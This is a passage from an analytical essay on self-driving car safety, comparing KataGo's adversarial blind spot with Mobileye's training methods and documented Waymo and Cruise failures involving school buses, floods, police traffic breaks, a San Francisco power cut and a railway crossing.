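Among the companies, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, makes the most direct use of self-play. It places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads and fills the scenes with rare, high-risk events. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told investors the company could run "a billion training hours overnight". Shashua argues that planning needs far more practice than perception because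 each action changes what other people do.

Mobileye supplements that practice with formal safety rules. The company's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a fast system that controls the car under those rules, and a slower one that interprets complicated scenes and advises the fast one. If a police officer blocks a lane, for example, the fast system should avoid hitting the officer, and the slower one should recognise that the officer is giving an instruction. Both this design and Waymo's have safeguards separate from the learned driver. A car that misjudges a scene on a real road can't start again as it could in a simulator, a point Waymo's Thirumalai also made to Axios.

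### Whether more practice reaches the rare cases

Mobileye's leaders also give one of the clearest arguments against relying on scale. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) start from the observation that a network's error tends to fall very slowly as its training data grows:

error ∝ N^(−α)

The error is proportional to N^−α, where N is the number of examples and α is often no more than about 0.1. With α at 0.1, reducing the error from one in 100 to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, would take 10,000^10, or 10^40, times as many examples, which is more than any fleet or simulator could supply.

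The reason is that training normally minimises the average error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road and faces oncoming traffic. A car might fail every time it meets this scene, but the scene is so rare that these failures hardly affect the average, so training does little to correct them. KataGo's weakness against rings persisted through millions of games in the same way, so a large volume of practice is not enough to remove such failures.

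The calculation doesn't rule out all simulated practice, because it assumes that the extra examples arrive in the same proportions as before. A simulator can produce fallen motorcyclists as often as its users like, and Gigaflow's training discarded much of the routine driving. Finding out which scenes to practise matters more, whether a person or a program does it.

Mobileye's proposal is to automate that search. A program called Meteor studies the driving system's mistakes, describes a type of scene that might explain them, and then finds or generates more examples. If the system keeps failing, those examples go into its training. In one case, Meteor suggested that a detector was overlooking pedestrians whose legs or heads were hidden. The method treats training as a game:

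minimise over the driving system [ maximise over scenes s ( average error in variations of s ) ]

Meteor searches for the type of scene with the worst average error, and training aims to reduce that error. Averaging over many variations prevents a single mislabelled picture from dominating. *Learning to drive via asymmetric self-play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a related idea from Waabi's researchers. It pairs a student with a teacher that searches for traffic scenes the teacher can handle but the student can't, which avoids wasting practice on impossible ones.

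The most useful thing that driving can borrow from games may be an opponent like KataGo's adversary, which could look for flaws in a car's driving before it carries passengers. But Meteor works from mistakes the system has already made on its training data, and it must be able to describe the type of scene in words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give examples of what it finds, including an aeroplane on the road, but no figures for how much safer a car becomes or how many dangerous scenes the search misses.

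## Cars that kept going when they should have waited

Robotaxis have already met many strange scenes on public roads, so there is now a record to set beside Cantrell's question about situations where the common-sense answer is to wait or go around. The pilot vehicle in Alberta, which one of Cantrell's readers offered as an example, called for waiting. The reader had a sign to follow, but it can't have done all the work. To get through safely, a driver in that position has to understand several things:

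- The wait is temporary, usually because traffic from the other direction is using the only open lane.
- The pilot vehicle is a guide, so nobody should overtake it even where there is room.
- Following it may mean crossing painted lines or driving on the wrong side of the road.
- The duty to follow ends when the pilot vehicle pulls aside at the far end of the works.

The pilot vehicle is there because people and machines are on the road ahead. A driver who understands that can work out all of this without a rule for each step.

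A driver who doesn't yet know the reason can still act sensibly by weighing the risk of going on against the cost of staying put. Waiting is the better choice when

p × H > D

Here p is the probability that something ahead makes it dangerous to go on, H is the harm that would follow, and D is the harm done by waiting. If H were 1,000 and D were 1, to use invented numbers, the driver should wait whenever the chance of danger is more than one in 1,000. A driver who doesn't know why the traffic has stopped should therefore nearly always wait at first. A self-driving car's software may not make this calculation explicitly, but it can still go wrong by misjudging p, H or D, and the cases below differ in which one it got wrong.

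### Stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Passing a bus with its arm out is illegal in every state, because children may be about to cross the road. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A careful driver stops and waits until the lights go off and the arm folds in.

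On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and found a school bus across its path, with lights flashing and children getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned slightly right to clear the corner of the bus, swung left across the front of it, close to the children, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. The driving was neat and would have been correct around a broken-down lorry. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably happened already.

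In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a feature designed to stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature began to cause trouble after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room.

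In terms of the formula, the software had penalised waiting far too heavily. A person can see that a bus with its stop arm out is staying put, so a car that waits is not obstructing it. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, when they looked into why their cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault.

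Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and that Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing the street. The Austin district also recorded four violations after the recall, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially since the update, and that it had worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. The data collection suggests that recognising the signals was also part of the difficulty.

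### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided four-lane street in Austin to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

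The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff. While it waited for a reply, another car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

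Until the reply, this car had done better than Cantrell would have predicted. It stopped when several drivers did not, and it asked for help with the right question. The human agent then gave the wrong answer. The case therefore counts against the fallback much more than against the car's perception. It also shows that independent layers multiply the protection only if any one of them can prevent the accident. Here the agent's answer overrode the car's decision to stop, so one mistake was enough to make it drive on.

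A large fleet will produce such errors even with good staff. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. To use invented numbers, if the cars asked staff about 500 of those encounters and staff got one answer in 100 wrong, five cars a week would pass a loading bus. Waiting a few more seconds would do almost no harm here, so Waymo could reasonably require a second person to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

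### How the school bus record compares with human drivers

The violations continued after January. The NTSB also took up an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the company finished the update. This is clear evidence that the update didn't fully fix the problem, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the update was much longer. Waymo says that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

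Human drivers pass school buses too, as the January video shows. Austin's school police told FOX 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 violations since the start of the school year, 24 of them to Waymo. Peña was confident that Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses, but Koopman roughly estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they were perhaps ten times worse.

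Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.34 per cent of the total, so its cars did better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.34 per cent of all encounters with stopped buses. That share seems high for one taxi company in a large city, which is a reason to lean towards Koopman's side, but nobody can check it without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

The district's police also pointed out that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This is limited evidence that people learn from a fine and Waymo doesn't, because one person meets few stopped buses in a semester and might well avoid a second fine by luck, while the comparison counts Waymo's whole fleet as a single driver. Still, Waymo's cars share software, so the company ought to be able to correct all of them at once after a single fine, which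 is impossible with a group of human drivers.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman listed other available precautions, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online services that track school buses. Either would have protected children without any improvement in the software, so the violations continued partly because of a decision by managers.

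Koopman also gave a technical reason to expect trouble. Drivers can go after stopping at an ordinary stop sign, but they must wait when a school bus displays one. He would expect a system that uses end-to-end machine learning to struggle with comparatively rare situations that have their own rules, though he did not claim that this caused the incidents. Waymo says that its design isn't purely end-to-end and attributes the incidents to a conflict between two aims. Whatever the cause, a car that has learned to stop and then go at thousands of ordinary stop signs has learned a habit that is wrong at a school bus, where it must keep waiting.

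### Police holding back traffic on Interstate 280

When something is lying on a Californian freeway, the Highway Patrol often makes a "traffic break". Patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow or stop everyone behind them until the road ahead is clear. They do much the same job as the pilot vehicle in Alberta, but without a sign to explain it. A careful driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably still stay back, because police usually have a reason for blocking a road.

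On 6 November 2026 a Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video recorded by passengers in another vehicle. The Waymo edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates, then a patrol car swerves into the gap and the Waymo moves back into line. Jalopnik's headline, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, is wrong, because the article itself explains that the officers stopped the car from getting past.

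The Highway Patrol said it ran the traffic break because of debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Jalopnik also mentions a construction vehicle ahead and workers standing on the freeway. If so, the car was heading for a gap that led towards people on foot. Nobody was hurt, but the officers had to improvise with their vehicles to prevent injuries, and California's motor vehicle department cited the car's attempt to pass the break when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

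Neither Waymo nor the Highway Patrol had given a cause when these accounts appeared. Two vehicles moving slowly with open road beside them look a lot like ordinary slow traffic, which a driver may overtake, so one guess is that the software treated them that way. The situation seems foreseeable, though, because traffic breaks are routine in California and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo had developed protocols for freeway driving with the Highway Patrol.

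There had also been a warning on the same freeway on 30 August 2025, when a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in both directions near Woodside and officers escorted stranded drivers back the wrong way to an exit. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) describes a Waymo with one passenger that tried to continue southbound until an officer took control of it. Driving the wrong way on a freeway is normally very dangerous, so a self-driving system should usually avoid it. But the drivers around the Waymo could see the fire and the officers, and understood that the usual rule no longer applied.

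### Flooded roads

Drivers should stop before a flooded road and turn back, because the water's depth and speed are hard to judge from the surface. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The company's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the car detected water that might be impossible to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away.

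It was luck that no passenger was in the car. In another case, a passenger had to climb out of a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater, according to a CNN investigation summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

In San Antonio, the car's sensors detected the water, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but if the water is deep, the car still enters the flood, only more slowly. The software needed to choose between stopping and carrying on, because a compromise can be worse than either choice in the situation that suits it.

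Waymo's report gives no cause for the behaviour, but it limits the defect to "higher speed roadways". One possible explanation is that the software was also avoiding the danger of stopping in fast traffic, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind. Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones lends this some support, because *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes part of that problem to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so it would have been reasonable for the software to account for that risk, but it would have given the risk too much weight compared with that of driving into a flood.

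The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo introduced its tighter weather and map limits on the day of the accident, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These restrictions keep cars away from floodwater but don't improve how the cars decide what to do when they reach it.

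### The same pickup truck, twice

The strangest case, and one of the least harmful, happened on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The wheels on the pickup's trailing axle were turned, so it hung out to one side at a constant angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right.

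A Waymo came up from behind in that lane and its front left corner struck the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop. A few minutes later a second Waymo caught up and struck the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, both were moving at close to the tow truck's speed, and the damage was minor, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed for 444 vehicles.

A careful driver would have hung back, if only because the towed pickup looked so odd. Waymo's software had detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Vehicles normally travel roughly forwards or backwards, and a towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup did neither. A person who sees the tow truck understands that it controls where the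 pickup goes, and expects the pickup to keep sliding along at the same angle.

Waymo called the scenario exceptionally rare. The arrangement of the two trucks surely was, but once it existed, it was no longer rare for any Waymo on that road. Two human drivers might also have both hit the pickup, but their mistakes would have been separate. The two Waymos ran the same software, so an error made by one was likely to be repeated by the next. Waymo started sending out a correction nine days later.

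### Which of these failures resemble KataGo's?

The towed pickup is the closest match to KataGo's failure. Like the ring of stones, it was a strange arrangement of familiar parts, and a person with no special training would have seen the danger. The software made a specific wrong prediction and the car acted on it, then a second car running the same software did the same, much as KataGo lost to the ring game after game. However, KataGo had estimated a high chance of winning, while Waymo has not published how confident its software was about the pickup. The harm was also small, since both collisions were light. Nobody had arranged the scene to fool a car, so the case shows that a driving system can fail in this way in ordinary traffic.

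The school bus recall was mostly due to an ordinary engineering fault. School buses are common, the law about them is simple, and Waymo attributes the fault to a conflict between stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way. The one similarity to KataGo is that Waymo changed its prediction method, presumably to improve driving in general, and the change made the cars worse in one situation, which its checks before release evidently didn't catch.

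The flood also looks like an ordinary fault, since the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. The remote assistant's answer was a human error. We can't tell what kind of failure occurred on Interstate 280 unless Waymo explains how its software classified the patrol cars. If it confidently classified them as slow traffic, the failure would be of the same kind as the one with the pickup.

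The cars also behaved differently from KataGo just before they failed. In Atlanta and Austin they stopped, in San Antonio the car slowed, and on Interstate 280 it hesitated. KataGo usually gave no such warning until the ring was almost lost. Most of these cars responded to the hazard to some degree but then proceeded too soon. There is more hope of preventing this kind of failure, because a fallback can build on the car's initial response.

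The error in most of these cases was to treat an obstacle as something to get past. That is usually good driving. A car that waited behind every parked delivery van would be useless, and the simulated cars in Apple's Gigaflow learned to get around stationary vehicles. But the shape and position of a school bus stopped with its arm out don't determine whether a car should go around it, and a car that is better at getting past obstacles will only pass the bus more smoothly. The car has to take into account why the bus has stopped, just as the driver in Alberta had to understand why a truck was leading the queue.

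A cruder rule would have prevented several of these incidents. Under this rule, a car that stops for something it can't explain stays stopped until the obstacle has gone. The Atlanta car would have waited for the children, and the San Antonio car would have stayed out of the water if it had stopped first. But the rule is safe only while D, the harm from waiting, stays low, and D can rise quickly if the stopped car is blocking an ambulance.

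## Cars that stopped when they should have moved or gone around

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The ability to stop is one of a driverless car's clearest advantages over a Go program, because it should turn most blunders into delays. The harm from a delay depends on where the car has stopped, how long it stays there, and how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

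### What happens when a car cannot continue

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the standard that supplies most of the industry's vocabulary. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some less automated cars may rely on a person in the driving seat to reach this condition, but a robotaxi has to reach it without human help.

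Several things can make a robotaxi give up on its planned trip:

- A sensor, computer or other part fails.
- Conditions leave the operational design domain, for example because thick fog comes down.
- The car detects that it has been in a collision.
- The software finds no path that it rates as safe enough, or cannot tell what it is looking at.

A car's software can detect a broken sensor fairly easily, because the data stop or make no sense, but it has more difficulty detecting that its own interpretation of the scene may be wrong.

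Under J3016, a car can reach the minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane or by making a longer manoeuvre that takes it out of traffic. Waymo's published safety report explains that its cars choose according to the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the fault. The choice affects D, the harm done by waiting, which has two parts:

D = M + r × t

The expected harm from a stop is M + rt, where M is the expected harm from the manoeuvre that brings the car to its stopping place, r is the harm it does there each minute, and t is the number of minutes before it moves again. Suppose the manoeuvre for stopping in the lane adds no harm, but the stopped car then does 1.1 units of harm a minute, while pulling over adds 5 units and then 0.1 a minute. The totals are equal after five minutes, so a car that will get help within seconds should stay in its lane, and one that will wait half an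 hour should pull over. Often the car can't predict how long it will wait.

J3016's definition is also narrower than D because it concerns only the risk of a crash. A stopped car that blocks the entrance to a fire station could satisfy it.

### Asking a person for help

A robotaxi often asks for remote assistance before it gives up. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it, and that if nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. In its own letter to Markey, Waymo described the exchange in more detail:

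1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on, as an extra check.
2. The system passes the request to an available agent with the right training for that kind of question. Nobody watches a particular car or group of cars.
3. The agent reviews the scene and replies, on average within seconds of the request. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, and others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
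4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and accepts, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car puts off a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request.

Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an agent answers. According to an earlier description of the service, from 2024, agents can view live video from the car's outside cameras, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also see the car's next planned move.

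Waymo's agents don't steer, with one possible exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. Its existence suggests that Waymo doesn't consider it safe enough to leave a car stopped in a fast lane.

Waymo designs its cars to find somewhere to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that this assumes the car can pull over without guidance. This matters because in August 2023 about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, stopped in the streets of San Francisco's North Beach, and Cruise blamed wireless networks overloaded by a music festival. Markey's office also found that none of the seven companies would disclose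 how often staff help their cars, so outsiders can't tell how much of a robotaxi's good record depends on that help.

Advice from remote agents can also make things worse, as it did when an agent misidentified a school bus in Austin. In May 2021 a Waymo in Chandler, Arizona, stopped at a right turn because cones closed the nearest lane of the road it was joining. A person would have turned into the next lane. Waymo later said that a remote agent had given the car incorrect guidance. The car then drove off as a roadside crew arrived to rescue it, and got stuck again further on. Requesting help was reasonable because the route was unclear, but the passenger still spent a long time in a car that was blocking traffic.

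Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues for judging whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. This is the right test, and the combination has a weakness that neither part has alone. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty when cars get confused at different times and places, but may be too few when many need help at once.

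Waits can grow from seconds to minutes when many cars request help at once. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so that 70 agents can handle 140 a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, a seventh more than the agents can handle, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take more than four minutes to reach an agent. The real limit may be lower, because agents can only take requests that match their training. Stationary cars also cause congestion, which can make the road harder for other cars to interpret and lead to more requests.

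### The freezing robot problem

A car can also get stuck when every part is working but the planner finds no acceptable way forward. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this as the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. When a crowd becomes complicated enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Yet Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a workable path usually exists.

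Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty about where people will walk had little to do with the problem, although a planner that allows for every direction each person might take will soon have possible positions covering all the free space. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a perfect forecast of each person's path would not be enough if the planner has no model of how people and the robot cooperate.

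Suppose a car is leaving a car park after a concert. One person walks past the exit every second, and the car needs a three-second gap. A perfect forecast of how people would walk if the car weren't there contains no such gap, so the car waits until the crowd has passed. A human driver edges forward, somebody slows down, and a gap opens.

The planner's mistake is to predict everyone's movements first and then look for a path between them, although their movements depend partly on what the car does. The remedy is to consider both together. In a simplified version, the planner gives each combination of movements a score:

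score = how natural the person's movement is × how well it keeps clear of the car

The table shows the calculation for one pedestrian if the car edges forward. The numbers are invented.

| | Person keeps walking | Person slows down |
|---|---|---|
| How natural the movement is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How well it keeps clear of the car | 0.001 | 1 |
| Score | 0.0009 | 0.1 |

The chance that the person keeps walking into the car's path is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.1), or about 0.9 per cent. A planner that left out the car's effect on the person would calculate that chance as 90 per cent and would not move the car.

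Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this kind of planner in 488 runs among real people. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version. Modelling cooperation improved safety as well as progress, although a small robot among pedestrians can do far less damage than a car.

This solution depends on people making room. The 0.001 in the table is based on the assumption that hardly anyone will walk into a moving car, which may be wrong for a small child or somebody looking at a phone. A car designed to rely too much on cooperation will push towards people who haven't noticed it, so fixing one kind of failure can cause the other. *Frozone* (2020) takes a more cautious approach, identifying pedestrians who are likely to make the robot freeze and steering around them early. But it acknowledges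 that above a certain density, a robot can't completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

Self-play has an advantage here because the simulated road users react to the car. Cars learned to merge in Apple's Gigaflow, and merging requires drivers to respond to one another. So self-play, which may have caused KataGo's blind spot, could help a car avoid freezing, as long as the simulated road users make room about as readily as real people do.

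In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that difficult situations in city streets would keep fully driverless cars further off than many engineers, journalists and car executives thought. He had already described everyday difficulties in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, using the streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many are narrow and one-way, and drivers and pedestrians constantly negotiate with each other. In a later article for IEEE Spectrum, he explained that he might step in front of a car at a stop sign without hesitating, or linger on the kerb and signal that he was about to cross.

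Brooks asked how people would feel about cars that couldn't take part in these exchanges, and how much performance the cars would have to give up to keep pedestrians safe. He was right to doubt the dates that many companies were promising in 2017, though robotaxis have since become routine in San Francisco, which also has plenty of awkward streets. His question about performance is still a good one, because a company can nearly always make a car more cautious, but some of that caution delays other road users.

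### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo's cars do this too. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.

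Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals were out by noon, and the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began sending cars back to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stayed where they were until an agent answered. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

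Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the 7,000 signals without such a stop. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

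*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes, on behalf of the city's emergency services, the harm the stalls did. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 pm had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. Another Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a building fire. The ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes had been dispatched at 5.14 pm. Stopped Waymos also blocked the city's public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

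While Waymo's stopped cars waited for staff to answer, emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times to get the cars moved. The dispatchers spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut. Dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. But the agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes that many more went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work.

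The trouble came from hundreds of cars waiting for confirmation at the same time, though it is sensible for a single car to wait a few seconds for it. Most of the cars interpreted the junctions correctly, so the failure was unlike KataGo's blunder with the ring. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (2026) reports that Sam Cooper of Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing that "we did not perform well".

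The fallback for a lost connection would not have solved this, because the delay came mainly from a shortage of free agents. A better fallback would also pull the car over when the wait grew too long. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests to staff. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now alert its cars to a regional outage, so they don't need to contact staff at dark signals. This should shorten the queue, but during an outage the cars will cross dark junctions without a check that Waymo once thought worth having.

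In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped across a road and blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*.

### The Fourth of July

San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people tried to leave the waterfront after fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. Entrepreneur reports that robotaxis blocked junctions and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours.

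Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began, and had later become immobilised in traffic lanes, trapping the city's shuttle buses (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

A single stopped robotaxi can cause a larger blockage when others stop behind it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at the junction of Lake and Arguello streets, with a line of other robotaxis stopped behind it instead of driving around it. A resident said that drivers further back slowly realised the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one by one. As Cantrell would expect of people, those drivers waited at first because a line of stationary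 cars usually means a queue, then realised they had no reason to wait.

The robotaxis and the cars that passed school buses made opposite mistakes because neither took account of why the vehicle in front had stopped. The mistake at Lake and Arguello seems easier to prevent, since the same company operated the disabled car and those behind it and could have sent them a signal that it was not going to move.

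Robotaxis had already blocked each other during the power cut. In March, Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had warned city supervisors that when the first car in a line can't determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

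That same evening, some Waymos sat still in traffic while at least two others drove over lit fireworks. One of those, which was empty, caught fire. Waymo could not have prevented both kinds of failure by making its cars either more or less cautious.

### Stopped at a railway crossing

On 16 November 2026, a Waymo backed through the crossing gates at the County Center–Little Italy trolley station in San Diego, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Two days later, the city's transit agency said it was looking into the cause and would report the incident to the state's motor vehicle department. Waymo didn't answer KPBS's questions about the incident.

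According to other reports, the car stopped on the tracks and the gates came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local station CBS 8, relays a security guard's account that two passengers got out when they saw the gates falling. The empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking the gate and its own rear window. Nobody was hurt. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* reports that the car had apparently made a wrong turn, though no official had confirmed this.

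The car should not have stopped on the tracks, but once it had, reversing was the right thing to do. American rail safety campaigns advise drivers caught between the gates to drive through them, because a broken gate is far better than a collision with a train. If the car's own software made that decision, it was right to break the ordinary rule against driving through a barrier, because the reason for the rule no longer applied.

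A rule to stay still until the obstacle has gone would have kept this car on the tracks, because the obstacle was the lowered gate. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts on if a car can't proceed, although they may use their own judgement and leave. Staying seated is good advice in most places, but the two people in San Diego were right to ignore it.

On 7 March 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between a railroad crossing's stop arm and the tracks as a train went by. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the lights had just begun to flash and the car could not stop before the arm without risking a collision from behind. Waymo said that the car made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and was in no danger. Land Line notes that Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (about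 4.6 metres) away. The decision is defensible if a vehicle really was close behind, but stopping that close to the tracks leaves little room for error. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it carried out more tests.

### The Cruise crash

In the worst case of this kind, a car that had already stopped started moving again to reach what its software treated as a safer place. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the signal near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her and ran over her before stopping.

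It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, driving about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 mph before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise said the car had tried to leave the lane "to avoid causing further road safety issues", which is the usual reason for pulling over after a minor collision.

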